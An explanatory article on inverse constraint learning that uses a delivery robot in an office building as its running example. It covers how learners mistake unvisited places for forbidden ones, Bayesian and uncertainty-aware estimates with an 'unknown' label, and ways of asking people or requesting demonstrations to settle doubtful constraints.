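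In this experiment, all the experts travelled from the same corner to the opposite one, so their tastes affected only the route between two fixed points. In Kim and colleagues' maze, the experts had ten different destinations, so they visited parts of the maze that they would have missed with a single task. Varying the destinations probably widens coverage more than varying the tastes, though neither paper compares the two.

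These results come from very small worlds in which the outcome of every move is certain, and the threshold that worked best on 25 tiles may not suit a building with thousands of places. An engineer with real recordings may also not know how many kinds of demonstrator they contain. Shah and colleagues warn that assuming the wrong number can merge different people into one distorted set of preferences or split one kind of person into several.

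### Choosing the next task

A company that can record more demonstrations should choose tasks that take demonstrators through the places where it is unsure of the prohibition. In the maze, the one-goal network blocked seven goal cells. Six are in a dead-end corridor down the right-hand side, and an expert travelling to the bottom right corner has to pass through all of them. The seventh is the top right corner. Two more tasks, one to each corner, would have taken experts through every blocked goal cell.

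Possible tasks can be compared by their touch probability. Suppose that one ordinary courier round in twenty would pass through a certain storeroom if it were permitted. After 45 rounds without a visit, the odds in favour of a prohibition have risen by a factor of about 10. Suppose instead that a technician has to inspect pipes on both sides of the storeroom, so that nine technicians in ten would walk through it if they could. A single inspection that avoids the room then raises the odds by the same factor. If the room is permitted, there is a 90 percent chance that the first technician will walk through it and show that there is no prohibition.

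These figures hold only if the learner's model of the new task is accurate and the technician chooses the route. If a supervisor tells the technician to go around, the detour isn't evidence of an access rule. The technician must also already know the access rules, since a newcomer might walk into a forbidden room by mistake and the learner would then treat the room as permitted.

Tasks that stay well away from any forbidden area are useful too. *DEMONSTRATE* (2025) uses demonstrations from several tasks to help a robot follow instructions in ordinary language. For each task, it collects equal numbers of demonstrations where avoiding the unsafe region changes the best path and demonstrations where it doesn't. The detours help locate the unsafe region. Demonstrations without detours can show what people prefer when no rule affects them, which makes it easier to tell a dislike from a prohibition.

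Sometimes no existing task takes demonstrators through the state in question, but changing the environment would. If the company closes the main hallway for a morning, couriers may have to use the east corridor to reach offices they visit every day. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applies this idea to learning rewards. The expert demonstrates the task in a series of selected environments, because even unlimited demonstrations in one fixed environment may not identify a suitable reward. The same reasoning applies to constraints, since a courier who always has a better route will never show whether the alternative is permitted.

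Kim and colleagues' method learns from whatever tasks the company has recorded, while some other algorithms choose tasks or query the expert.

### What variety cannot fix

New tasks don't help if all the demonstrators share the habit that caused the false prohibition. If everyone who works in the building still avoids the west stairwell after its repair, adding cleaners and technicians to the data makes the prohibition look better supported. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* describes the same problem in a recent variant of the game. Its learner assumes that experts follow a known controller except where safety requires otherwise. If they depart from that controller for any other reason, the learner marks the permitted states they skipped as forbidden. The paper's experiments don't measure how much this matters, because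 the simulated experts used the controller the learner assumed. The remedy for a shared habit is a demonstrator from outside the group, such as a contractor who knows the access rules but never learned the usual routes.

Even a large number of tasks may leave gaps in coverage. Qadri and colleagues used the multi-task game to learn about one circular obstacle from around 200 pairs of starting points and goals. They attribute the remaining errors partly to thin coverage by the experts in some places. They did not add more tasks because the method must train a new policy for each task whenever the constraint changes, which takes a lot of computation.

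Even with complete coverage, a constraint learned from one car may forbid states that are safe for a car with better brakes or steering. Qadri and colleagues learned separate constraints from an agile and a less agile simulated car, and each constraint roughly matched the states from which that car could not avoid the obstacle. They suggest recording experts with several vehicles, learning a constraint for each, and forbidding only the states that all the constraints forbid. Kim and colleagues left this minimum rule untested. It is better justified here because a state that is already a crash is forbidden for every vehicle, so it remains forbidden in the combined constraint as long as each separate constraint is accurate.

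Combining data from different people can also remove a true prohibition if they don't all follow the same rules. For example, a security guard might be allowed to enter a server room that is closed to couriers. If the learner treats the guard's visit as proof that the room is open to everyone, it will send the delivery robot inside. Liu and colleagues describe a method by Qiao and colleagues (2023) that sorts a mixed set of demonstrations by the agent that probably produced them, then learns a separate constraint for each agent. In an office, it would be simpler to record each demonstrator's job and access rights.

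Finally, if a rule depends on more than the current state, a demonstrator's visit does not show that the state is always permitted. If couriers may use the goods lift only after six in the evening, a recording of a courier in the lift at seven does not show that a robot may use it at noon. Cho, Jang and Park (2025), in *ILCL*, studied rules about order and timing, such as one that forbids an agent to enter a blue area until it has reached a green one. Experts enter blue areas only after reaching green ones, so a learner that judges each state separately may conclude that blue is always permitted. In new environments, the three methods they tested that judge states separately, including the one by Kim and colleagues, broke the true rules in more than 85.9 percent of trials on every task. Their own method, which learns rules about whole sequences, had lower violation rates on all the tasks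 but still broke the rule in 63.3 percent of trials on the hardest one, mostly by small margins.

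## Keeping unvisited states marked as unknown

Some places will stay unvisited no matter how many tasks and people the company records. A learner with only two labels has to mark each one as permitted or forbidden, even when the recordings support neither. A third label, *unknown*, avoids this.

Under this scheme, a state is permitted if someone bound by the same rules went there or a written rule allows it. It is forbidden if a prohibition is very likely (say, at least 95 percent) under every assumption about the demonstrators that the engineer considers reasonable. All other states are unknown.

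If the map labels every state either allowed or prohibited, an engineer who reads it later can't tell which prohibitions have evidence behind them. Adding an "unknown" label makes this clear and shows which places need checking. Whether the robot may enter an unknown place depends on how bad it would be to enter it wrongly or avoid it wrongly.

The constraints that Qadri and colleagues learned depended on the car, so an engineer who fits a robot with better brakes should mark the forbidden states near obstacles as unknown again. If the new robot is clumsier than the old one, the engineer should do the same for some permitted states.

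### How common prohibitions are

A *prior* is a probability assigned before looking at the demonstrations. If access lists from similar buildings show that 12 of 240 rooms are off limits, 5 percent is a reasonable prior for a room about which the engineer knows nothing else. Bayes' rule then gives the *posterior*, the probability after taking the demonstrations into account. For a state with touch probability p that none of N independent demonstrations visited,

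odds after = odds before × 1/(1 − p)^N.

In the three-route example, with the server room already ruled out, the car park has a touch probability of 4.7 percent. A 5 percent prior probability that the car park is prohibited gives odds of 1 to 19. Ten trips without a crossing multiply these odds by 1.6, raising the probability to 8 percent. A hundred such trips multiply the original odds by 129, raising the probability to 87 percent. Maximum likelihood estimation marks the car park as prohibited in both cases.

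| Prior probability of a prohibition | After 10 trips | After 100 trips |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 1.6% | 57% |
| 5% | 7.9% | 87% |
| 20% | 29% | 97% |
| 50% | 62% | 99% |

The probability that the server room is prohibited depends far less on the prior. Even with a prior of 5 percent, ten trips raise it above 99.99 percent.

A learner gets the 50 percent row if it treats all sets of constraints as equally plausible, as Scobee and Sastry do, because each state belongs to exactly half of the possible sets. On a floor of 100 rooms, it would expect about fifty to be closed. An engineer can do better by giving different places different priors, such as a high one for doors with card readers and a low one for ordinary corridors.

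Absences alone can never justify labeling a state "permitted". The factor 1/(1 − p)^N is never below 1, so each trip that misses a state either raises the probability of a prohibition or leaves it unchanged. A low prior doesn't justify the label either, because the 5 percent figure is for rooms in general and nobody has checked this particular room.

### How widely demonstrators would range

The 87 percent figure also assumes that the car park's touch probability is exactly 4.7 percent, a number derived from an assumed cost. Suppose the engineer knows only that between 1 and 10 percent of couriers would cross the car park if it were open. With the same prior of 5 percent and the same hundred trips, the probability of a prohibition is 13 percent if 1 percent would cross and above 99.9 percent if 10 percent would, so the car park's status is unknown.

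An *exploration prior* is an assumption, made before seeing the data, about how widely demonstrators would range if nothing were forbidden. It spreads probability over many values of p instead of picking one. A convenient choice is the *Beta distribution*, a family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two positive numbers. Beta(1, 20) has an average of 4.8 percent, almost the same as the original figure, and puts 80 percent of its weight between 0.5 and 11 percent. Averaged over this curve, the chance that N trips all miss an open car park is 20/(20 + N). After a hundred such trips, the odds of a prohibition have risen by a factor of 6 instead of 129, and its probability is 24 percent.

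The conclusion weakens this much because the recordings are also evidence about p. If nobody crosses in a hundred trips, a rule may be keeping people out, but it is also more likely than before that few couriers want to cross. Raising the probability of a prohibition to 95 percent would take 122 trips without a crossing if p were fixed at 4.7 percent, but 7,200 with the spread of values for p.

There may also be a chance that nobody would ever visit the state, whether or not a rule forbids it. The last column of the table below sets that chance at 20 percent and otherwise uses the same spread.

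| Trips without a crossing | p exactly 4.7% | p spread around 4.8% | Spread, plus a 20% chance that p is zero |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 7.9% | 7.3% | 6.7% |
| 100 | 87% | 24% | 14% |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | 73% | 20% |

In the last column, the probability never exceeds 21 percent, however many trips the company records. If w is the probability that couriers would never use the car park even if it were open, an open car park goes unvisited with probability at least w, so the lack of visits can't raise the odds that it is forbidden by more than a factor of 1/w. To get from a prior of 5 percent to a posterior of 95 percent, the engineer has to be at least 99.7 percent sure that couriers would sometimes use the car park if it were open.

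For the east corridor in a month without parcels, w is close to 1, so the probability of a prohibition stays near 5 percent and the corridor stays marked as unknown. The server room is on a shortcut, so it is hard to believe nobody would use it. Even if only 30 percent of couriers would use it, twenty trips without a visit bring the probability of a prohibition to 98.5 percent. Allowing for doubt about p therefore weakens the conclusion only slightly where the evidence is strong.

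### Sampling whole sets of constraints

On a real floor, whether one place is forbidden affects the evidence about others. A learner would ideally weigh every possible set of forbidden places, but there are too many. Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown (2022) instead sample the sets in *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning*.

Their program proposes a candidate set together with the size of the penalty for breaking it. It works out how a reward-seeking demonstrator would behave under that candidate, then uses this to calculate how probable the actual demonstrations are. The method is a form of *Markov chain Monte Carlo*, which moves from candidate to candidate so that, in the long run, each set appears in proportion to its posterior probability. If 79 of 1,000 sampled sets forbid the car park, the estimated probability that it is forbidden is about 8 percent. Successive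 samples resemble one another, so the estimate is less precise than one from 1,000 independent draws.

The samples also preserve dependencies between states that a list of separate probabilities would lose. On the grid used by Chou and colleagues, two cells remained in doubt because every better path through one also went through the other. With a prior of 5 percent for each cell, only the first is forbidden in about 49 percent of samples, only the second in another 49 percent, and both in about 3 percent. Each cell therefore has about a 51 percent probability of being forbidden and counts as unknown. But a path through both cells crosses a forbidden one in every sample, while a robot that treated the two probabilities as independent would estimate that risk at only 76 percent.

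The survey by Liu and colleagues describes summarising the samples by either the single most probable set or the average over all of them. The average shows how uncertain each prohibition is, while the single set marks each place as forbidden or not. In the three-route example with a prior of 5 percent, the most probable set leaves the car park open through 60 trips and forbids it from the 61st, when the probability of a prohibition is barely above one half.

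A place that demonstrators had no reason to visit keeps the probability of being forbidden that the prior gave it. According to the survey, Papadimitriou and colleagues started from an uninformative prior. If that prior treats all constraint sets as equally likely, the average for the east corridor stays at 50 percent, which at least suggests that its status is unknown. An engineer who then uses 50 percent as the cutoff between allowed and forbidden gives the corridor an arbitrary label.

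Papadimitriou and colleagues report more accurate constraints and safer policies than earlier methods, which returned a single estimate. The greater accuracy could come from fewer false prohibitions, fewer missed constraints, or both. The method can also use partial trajectories and suboptimal demonstrations. Its main limitation is scale. One version reduces computation by inferring constraints separately in parts of the environment and then combining them, but the survey still listed extending the method to continuous spaces as an open problem.

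*Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (Papadimitriou and Brown, 2024) removes the need to compute a new policy at every step. Someone sorts the recordings into ranked groups, such as rounds with no violations, small ones and serious ones. The program looks for constraints under which each better group scores higher by a margin. A recording's score depends only on the states in it, so a state that appears in none of the recordings can't affect the comparison. Its probability of being forbidden stays at the prior unless its penalty is tied to that of recorded states, such as by a shared floor type. The east corridor would rightly remain unknown, but the company needs recordings of people breaking rules to some degree.

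### Distributions from a neural network

In *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) replaced sampled sets with a neural network to handle a robot whose position and speed vary continuously. For each state and action, the network returns the two parameters of a Beta distribution over *feasibility*, which runs from 0 (forbidden) to 1 (permitted). They call the method *variational* because it approximates the posterior, which is too complicated to calculate, with a distribution from a simpler family.

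The two parameters of a Beta distribution give both an estimate and its uncertainty. Beta(2, 2) and Beta(200, 200) both average 0.5, but the first has a standard deviation of 0.22 and the second of 0.025. The wider curve reflects *epistemic uncertainty*, which comes from too little data and which more data could remove. A threshold on the average would treat the two curves alike, so a learner must also use the width to mark states as unknown.

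Liu, Luo and colleagues use the uncertainty differently. They require the agent to satisfy all the constraints sampled from the distribution, which they say makes its behaviour conservative. Suppose, as a simplification, that each sample either forbids or allows the east corridor, with a 5 percent chance of forbidding it. An agent that must obey twenty independent samples at once will find the corridor forbidden 64 percent of the time. A method that forbids whatever it is unsure of produces more false prohibitions, so an uncertainty estimate alone doesn't reduce them.

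Liu, Luo and colleagues also treat absence as evidence of danger. In their example, a robot sees that no expert went to certain places, and they call it "reasonable to infer that these locations must be unsafe". That inference fits their test rules, because they placed the boundaries where a reward-seeking agent would otherwise cross them. An expert's absence from the far side is therefore evidence of a rule, unlike a courier's absence from the east corridor.

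They compared their method with three others, including Anwar and colleagues', on five simulated robots and two highway driving tasks. Their method led to fewer violations of the true rule than Anwar and colleagues' on six of the seven tasks and earned more reward on five. But they counted only the reward that an agent collected without breaking a rule, so fewer violations could raise the reward figure even if the learned constraint forbade just as much.

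Results from two of the robots come closer to showing excessive prohibitions, because neither had a statistically significant difference in violations. For Ant, the variational method earned 60 percent more reward than the other method, which suggests that it forbade less permitted behaviour. For a walking robot, it earned 26 percent less, which suggests the reverse. These results suggest that modelling the uncertainty doesn't reliably raise or lower the number of false prohibitions.

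### A constraint strict enough for a chosen confidence

*Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lets the engineer choose how cautious to be by setting a confidence level, such as 90 percent. The method aims to return a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with that probability.

It also uses a Beta distribution, here over the feasibility of a whole path. In the paper's example, feasibility is the share of people who would judge the path safe. The method uses a low point on the distribution instead of the average. At 90 percent confidence, this is the value that the true feasibility exceeds with 90 percent probability. For a path with strong evidence in its favour, such as Beta(20, 1), that value is 0.89, and the path remains open.

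A path with no evidence either way is represented by the flat curve Beta(1, 1). Its value is 0.70 at 30 percent confidence, 0.50 at 50 percent and 0.10 at 90 percent, so the method rules the path out more firmly as the engineer asks for more confidence. This is confidence that the constraint is strict enough, not that each prohibition is true, and a constraint that forbids everything would satisfy the condition with certainty. Subramanian and colleagues look for the least restrictive constraint that meets the condition, but the condition itself guards only against missed constraints.

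In their experiments on the walking robot with 150 expert trajectories, violations and reward both fell each time they raised the confidence, from 30 to 50, 70 and then 90 percent. With confidence fixed at 80 percent, violations eventually dropped below 20 percent whether the method had 100, 200 or 300 trajectories, but reward rose with the number of trajectories. This fits the idea that more evidence allows a looser constraint at the same confidence.

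Subramanian and colleagues use this to test whether the company has enough data. The engineer sets a minimum reward, and if the robot can't reach it under the learned constraint, the company records more demonstrations. For the walking robot, higher minimums between 1,000 and 2,000 required more demonstrations. But this test can't detect a false prohibition on the east corridor while no parcels go there.

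An engineer could use the same curve to assign one of three labels. A path would be permitted if even the 10th percentile of its feasibility was high, forbidden if even the 90th percentile was low, and unknown otherwise. The flat curve, with 10th and 90th percentiles of 0.10 and 0.90, would be labeled unknown. Subramanian and colleagues did not test this use. An engineer would probably have to train their network twice, because the chosen confidence level affects training.

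The curve should also narrow only when demonstrations provide evidence about feasibility. Their network compares a path with each expert trajectory and adds up fractional counts for and against its feasibility, so the curve narrows as demonstrations accumulate. Sixty rounds that avoided the east corridor because it had no parcels could add sixty small counts against it. The curve would then be narrow and near zero, and reading it from both ends would not show that the corridor's feasibility is unknown.

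### Separating ignorance from randomness

Some uncertainty, called *aleatoric*, remains however much data the learner has. For example, a courier on a wet floor sometimes slips, and no number of recordings will let the learner predict at which step. *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) measures aleatoric uncertainty by the spread of predicted outcomes, and measures epistemic uncertainty separately.

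Confusing the two can lead to false prohibitions. If a wet floor borders an open stairwell, careful couriers will walk well back from the edge. A learner that ignores the risk of slipping expects them to take the shorter path beside the stairwell, and may infer a rule against that path to explain why they don't. *Uncertainty-aware Constraint Inference in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Xu and Liu, 2024) therefore estimates the whole range of total costs that a policy might incur, and can plan for the average of the worst quarter. In a grid where the agent already knew the forbidden cells, this planner kept farther from them than a standard one. A learner whose own policy keeps its distance in this way has less need of an extra prohibition to explain why careful people do the same.

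For epistemic uncertainty, Xu and Liu make several versions of the constraint network by randomly switching off some of its units, and measure how much the versions disagree. The measure is

H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction),

where H is *entropy*, the uncertainty of a yes-or-no prediction in bits. If two versions both give a path a 50 percent chance of being permitted, the difference is zero, since both treat the path as a toss-up. If one gives 1 percent and the other 99, the average is again 50 percent, but the difference is 0.92 bits. The second path is the one to mark as unknown.

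Xu and Liu then try to reduce this uncertainty by generating new training paths. One generator learns to produce paths like the experts', which the program labels permitted, and another produces paths like the learner's own, which it labels forbidden. A published map of a small grid shows that Anwar and colleagues' method marked cells as forbidden unnecessarily, and that these marks were weaker or absent with the generated paths. Xu and Liu do not count the cells, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

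They do report violations in three grids where the environment replaced 1 percent of the agent's moves with random ones:

| Method | Grid 1 | Grid 2 | Grid 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Anwar and colleagues | 53% | 33% | 63% |
| Liu, Luo and colleagues | 35% | 33% | 45% |
| Xu and Liu | 13% | 9% | 34% |

Xu and Liu's method also collected more reward than the other two in all three grids. It outperformed the 2022 variational method here, but still broke the rule in a third of runs on the hardest grid.

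The generated paths carry no new information about the rules, because nobody walked them and each path's label depends on which generator produced it. Training treats the east corridor as permitted if the expert generator happens to send a path through it, and as forbidden if the other generator does. Either way, the measured uncertainty may fall even though the company has learned nothing about the corridor. An engineer should use the original recordings to mark unknown states before adding any generated paths.

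### Confidence far from the data

A low uncertainty estimate can also be an accident of how a network extrapolates. Many networks are built from piecewise linear units, so their raw outputs continue in a straight line beyond the last training example. Liu, Luo and colleagues convert each of two raw outputs f into a parameter of a Beta distribution with the formula log(1 + e^f). If both outputs are 1 at the edge of the recorded area, the distribution there is Beta(1.3, 1.3), with an average feasibility of 50 percent and a standard deviation of 26 percentage points.

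If one output falls by 0.5 per metre beyond that point and the other rises by 0.5, they reach −4 and 6 after ten metres. The curve becomes Beta(0.02, 6.0), with an average feasibility of 0.3 percent and a standard deviation of 2 points. The network rates the place as almost certainly forbidden, even though there is no demonstration within ten metres. If the slopes were reversed, it would rate the place as almost certainly permitted, which could be dangerous.

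Training doesn't necessarily correct this. The variational method pulls each curve towards a prior, but only for states and actions in the training data. Comparing several versions of a network, as Xu and Liu do, helps only where the versions disagree. If they all continue the same slope past the last example, they may all give a place the same 1 percent chance of being permitted, which makes the measured epistemic uncertainty zero.

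One safeguard is to keep a separate record of which states the data cover. The engineer can require every "forbidden" label to rest on a stated comparison, such as a better path that demonstrators declined or a high probability of touching the state over many rounds. Without such a comparison, the state stays marked as unknown, whatever the network outputs.

Another approach is to use a model whose uncertainty grows away from the data. A *Gaussian process* estimates an unknown function by assuming that nearby points have similar values. With the usual settings, both its estimate and its uncertainty return to their prior values far from any data. The engineer still has to decide how far each observation should affect the estimates around it. If the model treats places ten metres apart as similar, and the east corridor begins five metres from the server room, the corridor will look partly forbidden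 because of the server room.

Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025), in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, train a Gaussian process on the available demonstrations to represent the unknown constraint. They use its posterior to choose start and goal points for the next demonstrations, add those demonstrations to the data, and retrain the model.

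## Asking people and testing carefully

A place marked as unknown stays that way until someone supplies new evidence. An engineer can ask a person who knows the rules, request a demonstration in which the demonstrator has a good reason to go there, or let the robot enter the place under controlled conditions.

A question works if the person knows the rule, understands which place or action the question refers to, and has this robot in mind when answering. A requested demonstration needs no shared vocabulary, but the demonstrator must know the rule and take the better path whenever it is available. Liu and colleagues point out that people can demonstrate only on systems they can operate directly, and that other researchers therefore have robots learn from people who step in to correct them. A cautious trial works only if a sensor or a supervisor notices a violation before it does serious damage.

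### What a question is worth

After ten trips without a crossing, the car park in the three-route example had a probability of about 8 percent of being forbidden. Suppose that using it is worth 10 to the company if it is permitted, that a violation costs 50, and that a question costs 1 in someone's time. Avoiding the car park yields 0. Entering without asking is worth, on average,

0.92 × 10 − 0.08 × 50 = 5.2.

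A robot that asks first enters only if the answer is yes, which is worth

0.92 × 10 − 1 = 8.2.

If a violation costs 500 instead, the comparison changes:

| Choice | Violation costs 50 | Violation costs 500 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Avoid the car park | 0 | 0 |
| Enter without asking | 5.2 | −30.8 |
| Ask first | 8.2 | 8.2 |

Entering without asking is now disastrous, but asking is as useful as before, because a robot that gets a correct answer never commits the violation.

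In general, let p be the probability that the place is forbidden, G the gain from using it if it is permitted, and L the loss from a violation. A correct answer is worth the smaller of (1 − p) × G and p × L. For the car park, this is 4 when L is 50 and 9.2 when L is 500. In the first case, the robot would have entered without asking, so the answer saves it from an expected loss. In the second, it would have stayed out, so the answer lets it make the deliveries if the car park is permitted.

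The robot can also reuse one answer on every later visit. If it would use the car park only once, for a gain of 0.5, a question with a penalty of 1 isn't worth asking. If it expects twenty such deliveries, the total gain is again 10, and asking is worthwhile.

### Asking only about what would change the plan

Nobody wants to answer questions about every unknown place in a building. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) studies how a robot can choose a few good questions. The robot sorts the features of its surroundings, such as whether a carpet is clean or a door is open, into free, locked and unknown. It treats unknown features as locked until a person says otherwise, and follows the best plan that changes only free features.

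This robot treats every unknown feature as off limits, but keeps those features on a separate list so it can ask about them. It doesn't learn from demonstrations, but an engineer could fill its lists from a map with three labels, entering permitted places as free, forbidden ones as locked and the rest as unknown.

In the paper's main example, the robot has to turn off a switch. The quickest route dirties a carpet. Other routes go through a closed door, and two of them also require moving a box. No best route would disturb a third box or another door, whatever the answers to other questions, so the robot doesn't need to ask about them. To find the relevant features, the program first plans as if nothing unknown were locked and notes what the plan would change. It then locks those features in various combinations and plans again until it finds no new features. The example has four relevant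 features, and the program can skip 11 of their 16 combinations.

Under this scheme, the delivery robot would not ask about the east corridor until the first parcel arrived for an office there, which is also when a false prohibition would begin to interfere with deliveries.

If the robot may interrupt its user only once, to ask about at most k features, Zhang, Durfee and Singh choose the question by *minimax regret*. The regret of a question is how much worse the robot ends up than if it had asked the best alternative, and the program picks the question whose largest possible regret is smallest. Suppose a delivery robot has a safe route and knows of three shortcuts, none of them known to be permitted. Crossing a carpeted lobby would save 6 minutes, taking the goods lift 5, and going through a glass door 2. With one question to ask:

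| Question about | Worst case | Minutes lost |
|---|---|---:|
| Lobby | Lobby closed, lift open | 5 |
| Goods lift | Lobby open | 6 |
| Glass door | Lobby open | 6 |

The robot therefore asks about the lobby. If it could ask about two places, it would choose the lobby and the lift, and would then lose at most 2 minutes.

This choice does not depend on probabilities. If the lobby had a 10 percent chance of being permitted and the lift a 90 percent chance, asking about the lobby would save 0.6 minutes on average and asking about the lift would save 4.5. An engineer with trustworthy priors like these should ask about the lift. Minimax regret is useful when no such priors are available.

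Zhang, Durfee and Singh tested the method in 1,500 simulated layouts of a six-by-six grid with ten carpets. The method always found a question as good as the best one from an exhaustive search, and took less time. Careful selection helped most when many features were relevant and the robot could ask about only a few. When it could ask about nearly all the unknown features, even random questions did well.

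The same measure can show when to stop asking. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012), which deals with unknown rewards rather than constraints, proposes stopping once the largest possible regret is acceptably low. If the lobby and the lift both turn out to be closed, the glass door can save at most 2 minutes, which the company may decide isn't worth another interruption.

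Sometimes the robot knows no safe plan. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020), in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, look for the fewest questions needed to find a safe plan or prove that none exists, given a prior probability that each feature is free to change. In one example, two routes both change a shared feature, which has a 50 percent chance of being free, and each route also changes one feature of its own, which has a 60 percent chance. A robot that first asks about the feature most likely to be free needs 2.24 questions on average. One that starts with the shared feature needs 1.7 on average, because a "no" rules out both routes.

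The best order depends on the priors. If the shared feature is 90 percent likely to be free and the other two only 10 percent, asking about the other two first takes 2.09 questions on average, against 2.71 for starting with the shared one. If both are refused, the task can't be done safely. In simulated layouts with 10 to 14 carpets, the paper's two selection rules came close to the smallest possible number of questions. Both rules favour features whose answers make the most progress towards finding a safe plan or proving that there is none.

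### Choosing questions from the posterior

Both papers assume that an answer about one feature gives no information about the others. The sampled constraint sets of Papadimitriou and colleagues don't require this assumption. On the 25-cell grid described earlier, at least one of the two doubtful cells had to be forbidden, so asking a person about the first nearly settles both. If the person says that the first is permitted, every sample that forbids it is discarded, and the second is certainly forbidden. If the person says that the first is forbidden, the probability that the second is forbidden returns to its prior of 5 percent.

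*Constraint Inference in Control and Reinforcement Learning* lists active learning, in which the learner chooses what data to collect next, as one use of this posterior. The method can also learn from isolated state-action pairs, so it can use an expert's answer to "what would you do here?" without a full demonstration. Qiu and colleagues object that this approach needs examples of both permitted and forbidden behaviour, which is a drawback where violations are dangerous.

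The learner still needs a way to rank questions. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes two approaches from research on learning rewards. Lopes and colleagues ask about the state where the expert's next action is most uncertain, measured by entropy. For each starting state, Brown and colleagues calculate a bound that the current policy's true loss exceeds only with a small chosen probability, and they ask about the state with the highest bound.

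Uncertainty and value can give opposite rankings. Consider three unknown places, with made-up figures:

| Place | Probability forbidden | Gain if permitted | Cost of a violation | Entropy, in bits | Value of a correct answer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Disused cupboard | 50% | 0.5 | 50 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Car park | 8% | 10 | 50 | 0.40 | 4.0 |
| Chemical store | 8% | 10 | 500 | 0.40 | 9.2 |

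A learner that asks wherever it is most uncertain will ask about the cupboard first, although the answer isn't worth a question. It will also treat the car park and the chemical store alike. Papadimitriou and Brown suggest, as future work, choosing questions partly by the severity of each constraint, which their method estimates from ranked groups of demonstrations.

The 2025 paper points out another weakness of asking for a single action, as Brown and colleagues do. A possible loss from some starting state may come from a choice much later on the route. Asking a courier which way to turn in the lobby won't resolve a doubt about a door on the third floor. The courier would have to show or describe the route as far as the door.

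### Requesting an informative demonstration

In Qiu and colleagues' GP-ACL algorithm, the learner chooses where a demonstration starts and ends so that the shortest path would enter the place it is unsure about. The demonstrator chooses the route, and now has a reason to go there that ordinary errands didn't provide.

The algorithm first looks for *tight points* in the existing demonstrations, where a path presses against the unknown boundary. It uses the KKT conditions to find steps that the cost function and the known constraints cannot explain. The conditions also give an estimate of the boundary's direction at each tight point. A Gaussian process then fits a function that is zero at these points and has the estimated slopes there.

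The algorithm draws several functions from this Gaussian process, each describing a boundary that fits the data. On each boundary, it finds the point where the Gaussian process is least certain, then looks for a start and a goal that should make the demonstrator pass close to that point. Suppose earlier routes have revealed the west side of a cordoned-off area but not the east side. The algorithm might pick a start to the north and a goal to the south so that the straight line between them cuts slightly into the suspected east side. A demonstrator who wants the shortest permitted path will then follow the edge and reveal where it is. This works only where the edge bulges outwards, so the algorithm also requests a second pair of endpoints suited to an edge that curves inwards.

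Qiu and colleagues compared GP-ACL with a baseline that used random sampling. They tested how accurately each method classified thousands of points as safe or unsafe. The table gives the share of points that each method misclassified in some of the simulations. The unicycle is a steered vehicle on a flat surface, and the quadcopter is a small aircraft with four rotors.

| Simulated task | Errors with GP-ACL | Errors with random sampling |
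|---|---:|---:|
| Unicycle, first obstacle | 0.04% | 2.12% |
| Unicycle, second obstacle | 0% | 0.88% |
| Unicycle, third obstacle | 0.44% | 5.08% |
| Quadcopter, hourglass-shaped obstacle | 0.81% | 5.77% |
| Point mass on a plane, box-shaped obstacle | 2.38% | 3.08% |

GP-ACL made fewer errors in every task, though the difference was small on the box-shaped obstacle. These error rates combine false prohibitions (false positives, in the paper's terms) with missed constraints (false negatives). The published maps show fewer of both with GP-ACL, especially near the obstacles' edges, but the paper doesn't count them separately. Separate counts would matter because an error rate of 5.08 percent could mean that about a third of the points marked as forbidden were really permitted. That would happen if a tenth of the space were forbidden and every error were a false prohibition.

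Qiu and colleagues also tested a robot arm with seven joints, both in simulation and with a physical obstacle. Their images again show fewer errors of both kinds than with random sampling. They give no accuracy figure for the arm, because a seven-dimensional space is hard to sample thoroughly.

The Gaussian process trains only on tight points, so a demonstration that passes straight through a doubtful area adds no data point there, even though it proves that the area is permitted. An engineer trying to remove false prohibitions should record such visits separately and let them override the fitted boundary.

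The requested endpoints may also be forbidden. The algorithm normally accepted an endpoint if it estimated at least a 55 percent chance that the endpoint was safe, and for some starting points it required only 30 percent. A person who knows the rules can refuse to start in a forbidden place, and the refusal would be useful evidence, but the published algorithm has no step for recording it. An optimisation program produced the demonstrations in the simulations, so the results don't show how well the method works with people who take detours or have habits.

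### Exploring where the constraint is uncertain

GP-ACL assumes that the learner knows how the system moves. Yue, Li and Liu (2024) drop that assumption in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. Their learner has to visit a state to find out what actions do there. On each visit, it also in effect asks the expert for one action, and that action is the evidence about the rule.

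For each state-action pair, the learner keeps an upper limit on the error in its estimated constraint. This limit shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of observations. The first of two algorithms, BEAR, treats the limit as a reward, so the learner explores where its estimates could be most wrong. The second, PCSE, considers only policies that might be the best, so it collects fewer observations in places that hardly matter.

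Yue and colleagues prove that both algorithms reach a chosen accuracy ε with high probability after a limited number of observations. For BEAR, this number grows at most in proportion to

S × A / ε²,

where S is the number of states and A the number of actions, leaving out logarithms and factors that depend on the task. Halving the permitted error therefore takes about four times as many observations. One of the omitted factors grows when the expert passes up only a small gain. If a forbidden shortcut is only slightly better than the permitted route, it takes far more data to establish that the expert is avoiding it.

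The guarantee covers the set of constraints that could explain the expert's behaviour with as few prohibitions as possible. Every constraint in the true set has a close match in the learned set, and vice versa. The guarantee doesn't establish which constraint is the actual rule, and it assumes that the learner knows the reward. In two of the paper's four test grids, the learned constraints never fully matched the true ones, because some forbidden cells had no effect on the expert's best route. The method leaves such cells unmarked, as it would the east corridor, so an engineer should treat unmarked cells as unknown rather than permitted.

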